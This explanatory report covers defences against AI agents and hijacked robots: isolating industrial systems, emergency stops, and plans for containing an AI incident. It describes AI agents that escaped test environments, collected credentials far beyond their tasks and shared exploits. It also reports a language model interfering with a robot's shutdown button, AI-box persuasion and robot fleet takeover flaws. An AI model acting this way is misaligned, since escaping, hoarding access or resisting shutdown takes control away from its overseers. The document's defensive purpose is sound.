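The agents also had a modest aim, which was to get a better score on a test. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. None of the incidents described here gave an agent control of a power grid, a waterworks or a robot, and each ended either on its own or because people stopped it.

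OpenAI's experiments seem to support this reading. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But the number of agents matters too. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold cut would turn 700 attackers into seven, but in July a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others joined in after a second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board.

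Carelessness also does not easily explain what happened after OpenAI started to be careful. On 5 July it fixed the flaws it knew about, and by 8 July agents had found others. It strengthened its defences in August, and a model got out again in September. When it then set agents to look for weaknesses, they found more. Each flaw was fairly ordinary, but agents now find flaws faster and share them with each other. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

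The incidents support part of Bostrom's argument. He predicted that agents with almost any goal would try to gather resources, and these agents collected passwords and administrator access far beyond what any single task needed. OpenAI noticed that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering whatever might be useful to the group. But Bostrom also expected agents to preserve themselves, and some of these agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. They also wrote down their intentions in plain words, whereas a treacherous turn requires hiding them. The evidence is fairly good that agents will pursue a task past its limits and cooperate to do so, but much weaker that they have a lasting ambition to gain power over people.

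Organisations that use agents rather than build them can probably learn most from the conditions that led to the incidents. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, told ITPro that an agent in a back-and-forth conversation is unlikely to commit a crime in the background. He thinks the risk rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long task with a hard-to-reach goal and leaves it unattended. The July agents were working under those conditions. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report when a task is impossible, and users can ask their agents to do the same. A water company that tells its agent to cut the electricity bill by 40%, for example, needs to let it report failure if the pumps cannot run on so little power.

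## Robots under outside control

None of the AI agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have taken over a robot. Security researchers have shown that an outsider could, most clearly with robots from Unitree, a Chinese company whose fairly cheap machines are already used around the world. Humans found the security flaws that make this possible, but an AI agent able to exploit them would gain the same control.

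### The Unitree flaws of 2025 and 2026

On 20 September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree robots that gives an intruder complete control of a robot's computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1 as affected. The intruder has to be within Bluetooth range of the first robot, but that robot can then take over other Unitree robots nearby, and each of those can take over more, without further human action. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid.

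Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarts the robot. Makris said that an intruder could also secretly copy its data and stop the owner from installing new software, including the repair. He was worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and who he said had ignored his attempts to contact them.

The researchers wrote to Unitree in May 2025 and went public after the company had stopped answering by July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Public records do not clearly show whether the fixes reached owners. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, lists no fixed version and recommends switching Bluetooth off, though the firm may not have updated the entry.

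In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, described new flaws in the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that, as before, the flaws gave complete control to someone within Bluetooth range, and a hacked robot could attack others of its kind. Laflamme wrote that an intruder could spy through the robot's camera and microphones, replace its onboard AI models, interfere with its vision and movement, or switch off its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), enough to hurt a child badly.

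This time Unitree cooperated. It fixed the part of the weakness in its cloud service within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme $5,000. Paganini says the remaining flaws, which are in the robot's software, are harder and slower to fix.

Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in the same room, so nobody knows how far it would go in practice. Each step needs another vulnerable robot within Bluetooth range, so an attack of this kind might spread through a warehouse full of G1s but would stop at the first robot in a laboratory that owns just one. An intruder needs a link that works at any distance to command robots in many cities at once.

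### Who can give a robot orders

A controller inside the robot turns a command such as "walk forward" into motor movements. The operator sends commands from an app or a handset, and a company with many robots usually has a fleet server that assigns jobs and routes. The manufacturer's cloud service collects status reports and distributes new software.

Some robots now have an AI model between the operator and the controller. A language model can turn an instruction such as "check the storeroom" into a series of ready-made commands. A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to produce the movements directly. Either kind can run on the robot or on a remote server.

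| Link | Normal use | What an intruder could command through it |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard controller | Moves the motors | One robot, plus any it can infect nearby |
| Operator's app or handset | Steers the robot and sets tasks | The robots tied to that operator's account |
| Owner's fleet server | Assigns jobs and routes | All of one owner's robots |
| Maker's cloud and updates | Collects data and sends new software | Potentially every connected robot of that make |
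| Shared AI model | Turns instructions into actions | Every robot that uses the altered model |

The robot's connection to its manufacturer's cloud servers is probably the most dangerous one. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the G1 humanoid robot connects to servers in China within seconds of starting and stays connected while it runs. A single program on the robot handles software updates and receives commands. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that the robot sends out sensor and status data every five minutes without notifying its operator. Someone who took over those servers might be able to command every connected G1, depending on what each robot checks before carrying out a command.

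Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran an AI agent on a G1. It went from gathering information to preparing an attack, with the maker's cloud as one possible target. This suggests that an attacker could use one captured robot to reach the whole fleet, but preparing an attack on a cloud service is much easier than carrying it out. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the three researchers called the G1's security architecture "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics", which implies that the other commercial robots they had observed were less well protected.

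A shared AI model could put a whole fleet of robots at risk even if no one hacks it. If a thousand delivery robots run copies of one model and training has given that model a bad goal, all thousand robots have that goal.

AI also makes it easier to program an unfamiliar robot. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers who were not robotics experts tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The team with help from the AI model Claude took about half as long as the team without it. The experiment was tiny, and people remained in charge of the programming, but an intruder's lack of robotics experience is probably less of an obstacle than it used to be.

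### Five million robots, most of them in factories

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

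These machines are mostly mechanical arms. The International Federation of Robotics separately counts service robots, including those that carry goods around warehouses and hospitals. Makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics.

The federation's figures do not show how many robots an outsider could reach over a network, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate. Probably only a small share of the 5 million can be reached directly from the internet, because factories usually keep robot controllers on internal networks. An intruder who has already broken into a factory's network could reach many more, since controllers often receive programs and report faults over it. If the shares were 2% and 40%, which are both guesses, 100,000 robots would be reachable from the internet and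 2 million from inside factory networks.

The share is probably higher for mobile service robots, because most of them receive their tasks over a wireless network, but there are far fewer of these robots.

Even an intruder who reaches a robot may not be able to command it. The market is split among many makers, whose robots use different software, passwords and programming languages, so an intruder would need a separate way into each make. The hostile software update that RAND warned about could reach millions of robots today only if one maker had that many connected, or if attacks on several makers succeeded at once.

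### What the machines can do without people

A typical factory arm is bolted to the floor and can reach only a few metres. It uses the tool fitted to it and works on parts that conveyors or people bring. An intruder could make a welding arm ruin a car body or swing at a technician inside its fence, but could not send it elsewhere, such as to an electrical substation. The arm runs on the building's electricity, so staff can switch it off at the supply.

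Mobile robots can go further, but their batteries typically last only hours. Many warehouse robots find their own charging stations and could keep running for as long as the building has power, while a delivery robot that stays out on the street soon runs out of charge.

All robots wear out, and people still repair and replace them. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, but the total in use grew by about 410,000, which implies that roughly 190,000 older ones left service.

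Dexterity may be the hardest limit. A robot that carries parcels can't open an electrical cabinet and change a fuse. Humanoids might eventually do such work because they can use tools and stairs made for people. But their dexterity, durability, energy use and maintenance costs are still unproven, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). In Anthropic's experiment, even the team with AI help made substantial progress but didn't get a robot dog to fetch a ball entirely by itself.

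With the robots of 2026, an intruder could therefore stop work, break things, spy on people and injure those nearby. That could be very damaging if it happened in thousands of warehouses on the same day. Running factories for years against the wishes of everyone there would require far more robots, and much better ones.

### Stops and limits outside the AI's reach

A hard-wired emergency stop is the simplest defence. Pressing it opens an electrical circuit and cuts power to the motors, whatever the robot's computer is doing. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steering a robot dog interfered with its own shutdown after it detected a person pressing the stop button, in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The button in that test, unlike a hard-wired stop, worked through software that the model could access.

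The model may have interfered for reasons other than survival. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier, purely on-screen test by Palisade and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when the researchers told it clearly that shutdown came first. In the robot test, explicit instructions reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in simulation. Whatever the motive, the robot keeps moving after someone presses the button, so the stop should not depend on the model understanding its instructions.

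Limits on speed and force can work in the same way. A separate safety controller measures how fast and how hard the robot moves and cuts the power if either exceeds a set value, whatever the AI commands. Laflamme's claim that an intruder could switch off the G1's collision detection suggests that this protection runs in software the intruder can change. A buyer can ask the maker which limits would still hold if someone had complete control of the main computer.

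Low limits on speed and force make a robot less useful. An arm strong enough to lift car doors can also crush a person, so factories put a fence around it and cut the power when someone opens the gate. A robot that stays within its limits can still do harm, for example by blocking a fire exit or delivering the wrong medicine.

### Updates, working offline and recalls

Makers can protect updates by designing robots to install only software with a digital signature that only the maker can produce. This doesn't help if an intruder has stolen the maker's signing key, or if the maker itself sends out a bad update. An owner with a large fleet can reduce these risks by installing each update on a few robots first and waiting some days before updating the rest.

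Another option is to run the robots without the maker's cloud. IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. He told the magazine, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Most owners can't do that, so they should check before buying whether the robot works with its outside connections switched off. An offline robot doesn't receive software fixes automatically, so someone has to install them by hand.

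The maker's cloud is also the quickest way to fix a fleet. When Unitree added the missing check to its cloud service in the summer of 2026, it closed that route into every G1 at once, without changing the robots themselves. Repairs to the robots' own software have to reach each machine. Cutting off the cloud permanently therefore has a drawback, and for some owners a connection they can open for updates and then close may be better.

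RAND's players wanted stop switches and agreements with makers. A single company can arrange both when it buys robots. The contract can name a night-time contact, set a deadline for confirming a reported flaw, and require the maker to help take robots out of service. The owner needs a list of its robots with their locations and software versions. It also needs a way to shut the robots down without the maker's help, because a maker may stop answering, as Unitree did in July 2025.

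### The EU's rules for machines

Makers that sell in the EU will soon have to build some of these protections in. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines in general, and several of its requirements for control systems matter if an outsider gets into a robot:

- The stop control takes priority over the start controls.
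- The emergency stop works at all times, whatever mode the machine is in.
- After an emergency stop, the machine stays stopped until someone releases the device, and releasing it does not restart the machine.
- Losing power or the network connection must not create a danger, start the machine unexpectedly or prevent it from stopping.
- If machines work together, the stop must also halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

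The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders that could create a danger. Emergency stops must work at all times, but the regulation does not require them to use a wired circuit. A stop that an intruder could disable through the network would probably not meet this requirement, so a maker that relies on software would need strong evidence that an intruder could not do so.

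Manufacturers have to meet these requirements before they put a machine on the market or into service, so most of the 5 million industrial robots already at work will still have whatever protections they were sold with.

The rules on AI in machines will take longer. A law in force since 27 July 2026 moves them from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. The general safety requirements apply in the meantime, but EUROGIP notes that the effect on AI systems will depend on what the Commission writes.

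### When nobody is near the machine

An emergency stop works only if someone can reach it. There may be nobody near a delivery robot at three in the morning, and a company with a thousand robots on the streets doesn't have enough people to send one to each robot. Approaching a robot that has already hurt someone may also be dangerous. The European Union treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

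A remote stop command avoids the walk, but it travels over a network that the intruder may control. A better arrangement is for the robot to stop by itself unless it keeps receiving a signal from a separate transmitter, which staff can switch off. This is a circuit breaker in the sense used earlier, and it should run on hardware that the robot's main computer can't change. It can still fail if the intruder learns to imitate the signal, and vandals can easily halt the whole fleet by jamming the radio. Such a halt may be acceptable for robots delivering parcels, but it is harder to accept for a robot carrying blood samples through a hospital.

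Stopping a robot can also create dangers. A humanoid that suddenly loses power may fall on someone, and a delivery robot may stop in the middle of a road. The EU requires an emergency stop to work without adding new risks, so the maker has to decide in advance how each machine can stop safely. For example, a humanoid might crouch before its motors switch off, but the computer then has to stay in control for another second or two.

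If the robots ignore every command and nobody can safely approach them, staff can cut power to the charging stations, keep people away and wait for the batteries to run down.

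## Isolating systems from networks

Keeping a robot off its maker's cloud is one form of isolation. The word covers three measures, and each guards against a different failure.

A developer can confine an AI by running it from the start on machines with no connection to outside networks. This helps if that AI turns out to be misaligned, but it does not protect a water company if another developer's model escapes.

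The water company can separate its pump controllers from outside networks in normal times, with an air gap or segmentation. This helps against attacks over a network, whether by a criminal, a state or an AI. It doesn't help against faulty software the company has installed next to the pumps.

The company can also keep its links and be ready to cut them in an emergency. Waterfall Security's *Advice for isolating vital systems* quotes official guidance that defines isolation as "the ability to disconnect systems and continue operating independently when required". Disconnecting helps when an attack has started in the office network or at a supplier and hasn't yet reached the pumps, but it comes too late if the intruder is already in the controllers.

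### What the halting problem implies for confinement

Many researchers doubt that confinement can last. Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), quotes a summary of the field that describes the general view as being that confinement is "impossible to successfully maintain". The best-known mathematical argument for this is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021), who use "containment" to mean confinement.

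Their proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no general procedure can answer this for every program and input. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
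2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and, if T ever stops, starts a routine that harms people. T does no harm itself, because it only computes.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops. If T runs forever, the harmful routine never starts.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs forever. The checker has solved the halting problem for T, and the same trick works for every other program.
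5. Turing and Church proved that nothing can do this, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a general-purpose computer can run, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. A control system that blocked the AI's harmful actions and allowed all the others would need the impossible checker. They also conclude from Rice's theorem, a related result, that no general test can determine whether a program is superintelligent.

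These assumptions are so mild that the theorem also covers ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that trusting a superintelligence without such a proof would be justified.

### Why an offline machine need not fail

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker could still be right about many programs and give no answer for the rest. For example, a program that prints the date and then stops will clearly halt. Yampolskiy raises this objection, noting that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point about results on how long computations take: a problem can be intractable in general while a particular case is easy to solve.

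A cautious keeper could therefore run only the programs that a limited checker has cleared. This would reject many harmless programs but let no harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, which proves such properties, works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so narrow. They are probably right, but their argument is about how useful a verified machine could be and doesn't show that such a machine would escape.

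The proof is also about predicting harm, which a physical barrier doesn't require. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if its keepers can stop its harmful actions and still allow the others. A computer in a locked room with no network card, radio or motor doesn't meet that definition, because the room blocks everything, but it may still be safe. Whether a signal gets out depends on cables, radio waves and visitors, not on the halting problem. OpenAI's agents broke their isolation in July 2026 through particular software flaws, which engineers could have found and fixed.

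Turing's theoretical machines also have unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, then, someone could work out whether a program on a real computer will halt, though for most programs it would take far too long.

### Reading the answers

Completely isolating a superintelligence would make it useless. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such isolation is possible but object that it would forgo the enormous benefits of having one. However, once people read the machine's answers and act on them, it can affect the world through those people.

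The danger of acting on a confined AI's answers depends largely on what kind of answer its operators accept. Suppose a water company asks a confined AI for tomorrow's pump schedule, and an engineer types it in by hand. Because the schedule is only a list of times and pump numbers, a simple program can check that pressure and reservoir levels would stay within safe limits, even if nobody can verify the AI itself. This method would be much less useful for a new medicine, since no simple program can predict everything the medicine will do in a human body. Confinement therefore limits a superintelligence's usefulness most on the hard problems for which people would most want it.

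An AI that answers in ordinary language can also try to persuade its keepers to let it out. Yudkowsky tested this in a role-play called the AI box experiment, in which he played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, the AI side won often, but not always. A few games between humans are weak evidence. A superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but his gatekeepers also knew that giving in would have no real consequences.

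Requiring several people to agree makes persuasion harder. If each of three keepers has a 20% chance of giving in and they decide independently, the chance that all three do is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But an argument that convinces one keeper may well convince the others. If the second and third each have an 80% chance of giving in once the first has, the chance rises to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%. It therefore matters that the keepers have different backgrounds and don't discuss the AI's request with one another before deciding.

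### Zones, one-way links and remote access

Many organisations run industrial plant that an outsider could reach, though few will ever have to confine a superintelligence. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI in such plant. In 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and many of the same partners published advice on network connections, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. The NCSC had state-backed attackers and politically motivated hackers in mind, but most of its measures work the same way against an AI with similar skills.

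CISA divides a plant into levels, with sensors and valves at level 0, their controllers at level 1, the control screens for a single process at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Simple predictive models, such as one that detects a failing pump, typically work at the lower levels. Language models typically work in the business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant. NCSC adds that monitoring, analysis and business systems should not be able to control the equipment directly. Under that rule, an AI agent in the business network could propose lowering the water pressure at night, but an operator would have to make the change.

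NCSC recommends blocking all traffic between network zones except what the plant needs. Zones can be small enough that a sensor can communicate only with its own controller. An intruder who gets into one zone then has to find a way into the next, and each attempt gives staff another chance to notice. Systems that deal with the outside should sit in a buffer zone between the office and the plant.

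**One-way links.** The plant should open connections outwards and accept none from outside. A firewall can enforce this, but someone may change its settings by mistake. A data diode enforces it with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. The plant can use one to send reservoir levels to a copy of its records in the buffer zone, where office staff can read them. Wrong settings let AI agents out of several test environments in 2026, so a diode, which has no such settings, may be worth its higher price. NCSC warns against installing a second diode in the opposite direction and leaving software to handle incoming data, since this restores the two-way connection.

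**Remote access.** Equipment makers often have a permanent connection to the machines they maintain. The NCSC recommends opening it only for a particular job. The maker's technician then connects to a gateway in the buffer zone, and the gateway records the commands and passes them on. Companies also have to look for forgotten connections, such as an unsecured radio link that is missing from the network diagram.

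Even a complete air gap doesn't stop everything. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, crossed one to reach the controllers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on a USB stick. Malicious software can also enter a plant on a contractor's laptop or in an update from a compromised supplier. The NCSC tells buyers to find out which components a product contains, because an undocumented device may add an unplanned connection.

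If the links fail, staff may have to run the plant by hand. NCSC wants operators to have a clear procedure for this and to test it. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. An air gap gives little protection if an AI agent inside it is the only thing that can run the pumps.

### Disconnecting in an emergency

A company with a more finely divided network has to disconnect less of it in an emergency. NCSC describes three ways to disconnect. A company with a single undivided network can only disconnect the whole site. One with separate, well-guarded routes can close a single route, such as the one used by a supplier that has just reported a break-in. One with data diodes can leave those links running and disconnect everything else, so that staff elsewhere can still see what the plant is doing.

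The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) calls for operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while keeping essential services going, and to rebuild those systems quickly. The directorate published more detailed instructions with CISA and other partners on 28 July 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). According to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), operators begin by identifying their vital systems and most critical customers, then sort their networks by how critical and how trustworthy they are.

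CISA runs its own programme, also called CI Fortify. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* describes how an isolated operator may have to work for weeks or months without vendor support, remote monitoring, cloud software and the company's own business network, all at once.

Less obvious dependencies can cause just as much trouble. For example, if plant operators log in through a server at head office, cutting the office link locks them out of their own controls. The Australian guidance, as quoted by Waterfall Security, tells operators to set up local replacements for such services and to build the disconnection points in advance.

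An isolated plant can still run automatically, because its controllers and sensors remain connected to one another. Staff need to run it manually if they can't trust the controllers either. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA wants operators to rehearse manual operation in case isolation fails. A plant may need only a few extra people to run in isolation for three months, but many to run by hand for a week.

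Preparation also lets a company disconnect sooner. Managers can disconnect on suspicion if isolation will only delay some reports and require a few site visits. If it would stop the water supply, they will wait until they are sure of an attack, and by then the intruder may have reached the pumps.

### Limits that apply to a superintelligence

Most of these defences assume an attacker of roughly human ability. Michael Vermeer, who worked on RAND's extinction study, and his colleague Chad Heitzenrater proposed in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025) that some defences could hold against a much more capable attacker. They suggest building on limits that even a superintelligence can't escape. These limits come from computational complexity (how much work a problem takes), information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

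In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time they give AIvan more abilities, the defenders add a layer of protection. First the defenders move their encryption keys offline. They then shield the equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of random numbers that only Alice and Bob have and that they never reuse.

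A one-time pad keeps a message secret however clever the attacker is. Suppose Alice wants to send a chlorine setting of 4, and the next digit on the pad is 7. She adds them, keeps only the last digit of 11, and sends 1. If the attacker, AIvan, intercepts the 1, the setting could be 1 with a pad digit of 0, or 0 with a pad digit of 1, or 9 with a pad digit of 2, and so on through all ten possibilities. Each pad digit is equally likely, so the intercepted digit gives AIvan no reason to prefer one setting to another.

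Alice also needs a code that lets Bob detect changes to a message, because secrecy alone doesn't prevent them. Without the code, if AIvan can change the 1 to a 2, Bob will subtract 7, get a setting of 5 and add too much chlorine, even though AIvan never learned the original setting. Someone also has to deliver a pad as long as all the messages together, which is practical for a few emergency commands but not for a whole control network.

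Some of these limits are firmer than others. The secrecy of a one-time pad is mathematically proven, whereas encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve, and a superintelligence might find one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that people overrate computational difficulty as an obstacle to AI, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring large returns. That argument is about what AI can achieve in the world rather than about codes, and cryptographers deliberately choose problems that are hard in nearly every case they test, though they may still have missed a shortcut.

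Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy, and to raise the chance that someone notices the attack. They don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

One objection is that AIvan could persuade Bob to hand over the pad instead of trying to break the code. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that human manipulation gets round both encryption and shielding, and that Stuxnet has shown the weakness of air gaps. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", routes that bypass the security system. They reply that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the attacker, and that requiring several people to approve a step makes persuasion harder still. Their reply seems right for an AI that has to reveal itself to ask, but less convincing for one that can imitate a manager's voice on the phone.

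An intruder could also attack through the supply chain, by tampering with the device that generates the random numbers before Alice buys it. The numbers would then no longer be random, and the proof would no longer apply. A buyer can reduce this risk by combining devices from several makers, but can't remove it.

The essay also objects that repeated security reviews could take years, which may be too slow if AI improves quickly, and that the world has far too many weapons, power plants and water supplies to protect them all. It still describes a major advantage of defending these targets, which is that the defences would work against any AI, including a freely available model used by a criminal, which no developer can confine. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* lists as an open question which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence.

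The most useful physical limits for a water company are simple. For example, software cannot turn a valve that has no motor. A superintelligence would have to get a person or a robot to turn it, which would take longer and be easier to notice than sending a command.

### A water company cuts its connections

An imaginary company has 150,000 customers, two treatment works and 20 pumping stations. It already has valves that staff can turn by hand. All the prices here are assumptions, including labour at $60 an hour, and a real company should replace them with its own.

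To list the connections, two engineers spend four weeks walking round the sites, tracing cables and looking for radio equipment. Their 320 hours cost $19,200, and 80 hours of a specialist's help at $150 an hour cost another $12,000, for a total of $31,200. They find five connections and a laptop that regularly carries software into the plant, which belongs on the list even though it isn't a permanent link.

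Six people from operations, IT and management meet for two days, at a cost of $5,760, to rank the six network connections. For each connection, they ask whether an outsider could use it to change the pumps or the chlorine dose, and how long the works could manage without it. An outsider could use any of the six, so the group ranks them by how long the works could manage without them, starting with the longest.

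**Deciding what to cut.** The company makes these changes:

| Connection | How long the works can manage without it | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten mobile modem at a pumping station | Forever | Remove it | $480 |
| AI agent that sets the pump schedule | Indefinitely, with a higher electricity bill | Let it propose a schedule for an operator to enter | $10,950 a year |
| Chlorine equipment maker's remote access | Months, with site visits | Close it, and open it through a gateway for each job | $40,000 |
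| Contractor's laptop for software updates | Months | Use a company laptop that stays on site, and test updates first | $15,000 |
| Two-way link to the office | Weeks | Replace it with a data diode | $60,000 |
| Radio links to the pumping stations | Hours | Keep them, but make controllers reject commands from unknown senders | $30,000 |

The one-off changes cost $145,480. The AI agent also requires half an hour of an operator's time each day, and the company may lose some of the electricity savings because an operator reacts more slowly than software. But the agent can no longer adjust the pumps by itself, even if its goal is badly chosen or an intruder takes it over.

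In an emergency, the duty manager can now unplug the gateway without asking anyone, and leave the diode running. The radio links are more difficult because if staff suspect that an intruder is using them, they have to send people to the pumping stations within hours.

To rehearse a week of manual operation, the company switches off automatic control. Each treatment works needs two people at all times, and six of the pumping stations need one each. Staffing these ten posts for 168 hours takes 1,680 hours of work. Two crews of two visit the other stations for twelve hours a day, which adds 336 hours. The total is 2,016 hours, or $120,960, although some of these people would have been at work anyway. Two days of training for 50 people cost $48,000, and less efficient pumping adds perhaps $8,000, bringing the cost of the rehearsal to $176,960.

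Finding enough people may be a bigger problem than the cost. Covering 2,016 hours at 40 hours each takes about 50 trained people, and a company of this size may have only 30. It could train office staff for the simpler posts, ask retired operators to help, or agree to share staff with a neighbouring company. Sharing staff fails if an attack hits both companies at once.

A mistake in the rehearsal could also harm customers. The company should start by running one pumping station for an afternoon, then one treatment works for a day, and attempt the full week only if both go well. It should take more water samples than usual, keep the independent safety cut-off on the chlorine equipment and decide in advance when to return to automatic control.

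All these steps cost $414,150 over five years with a single rehearsal. In the earlier ransomware example, halving the damage saved $500,000 on average. If these preparations did the same, they would pay for themselves even if AI posed no risk. A second week-long rehearsal would add $128,960 and bring the total above $500,000, whereas a two-day refresher would add about $37,000 and keep it below.

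A week of manual operation is enough only if the company can restore clean controllers within that week. If rebuilding them takes a month, the same 50 people would need to keep operations running manually for the whole month, at a cost of more than $500,000 in wages.

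## Plans for regaining control after an incident

Cutting the links gives the water company time, but someone still has to remove the intruder and decide when it is safe to reconnect. Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 covers these later steps for incidents much larger than one company's. He splits the response into containment, which stops the incident, and threat neutralisation, which removes the AI to prevent a recurrence, with recovery coming afterwards. He also wants governments to build up reserves and defences beforehand so that people could live through a shutdown.

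### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher divides the incidents people can recover from into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control because of how their systems interact. In an accidental incident, for example, agents may respond to each other too fast for anyone to step in, or compete for electricity or money until it runs out.

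An accidental runaway usually stops once something breaks the connection that sustains it. If two purchasing agents keep outbidding each other, taking one offline ends the problem, and it won't try to reconnect. Circuit breakers suit these incidents because they trip automatically and staff can reset them quickly. Gruetzemacher's examples include power grids, which disconnect automatically when their frequency strays too far. He wants breakers for single sites, whole countries and the world, and a compromised breaker should leave systems disconnected.

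A hostile AI can adapt, for example by staying just below the limit that trips the breaker or by waiting for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Each step up needs approval from someone more senior and stays in force until checks confirm that the AI is contained. Approval is required because the higher steps do great damage and are hard to reverse, but waiting for it gives the AI more time.

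This scheme is poorly suited to gradual dependence on AI. Gruetzemacher counts such dependence as accidental, but a decline over twenty years has no sudden event to trip a breaker, and by the end people might not manage without the systems the breaker would cut off.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher ranks five targets for containment roughly by how much shutting them down would hurt people: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. An AI operating worldwide would need all five, but some might be enough to keep it running in one region.

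| Class | Reach | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of the affected systems, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, steps that a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Network segmentation or shutdown, denial of computing power, joint action with other countries | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, segmentation of national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
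| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

As a rule, Gruetzemacher would use a class of measures only when the incident threatens to do about as much damage as the measures themselves. Class 2 could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether, and requires very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic. This seems inconsistent with the Class 2 breakers he lists, but he allows for extreme cases in which an AI has already crippled people's ability to respond.

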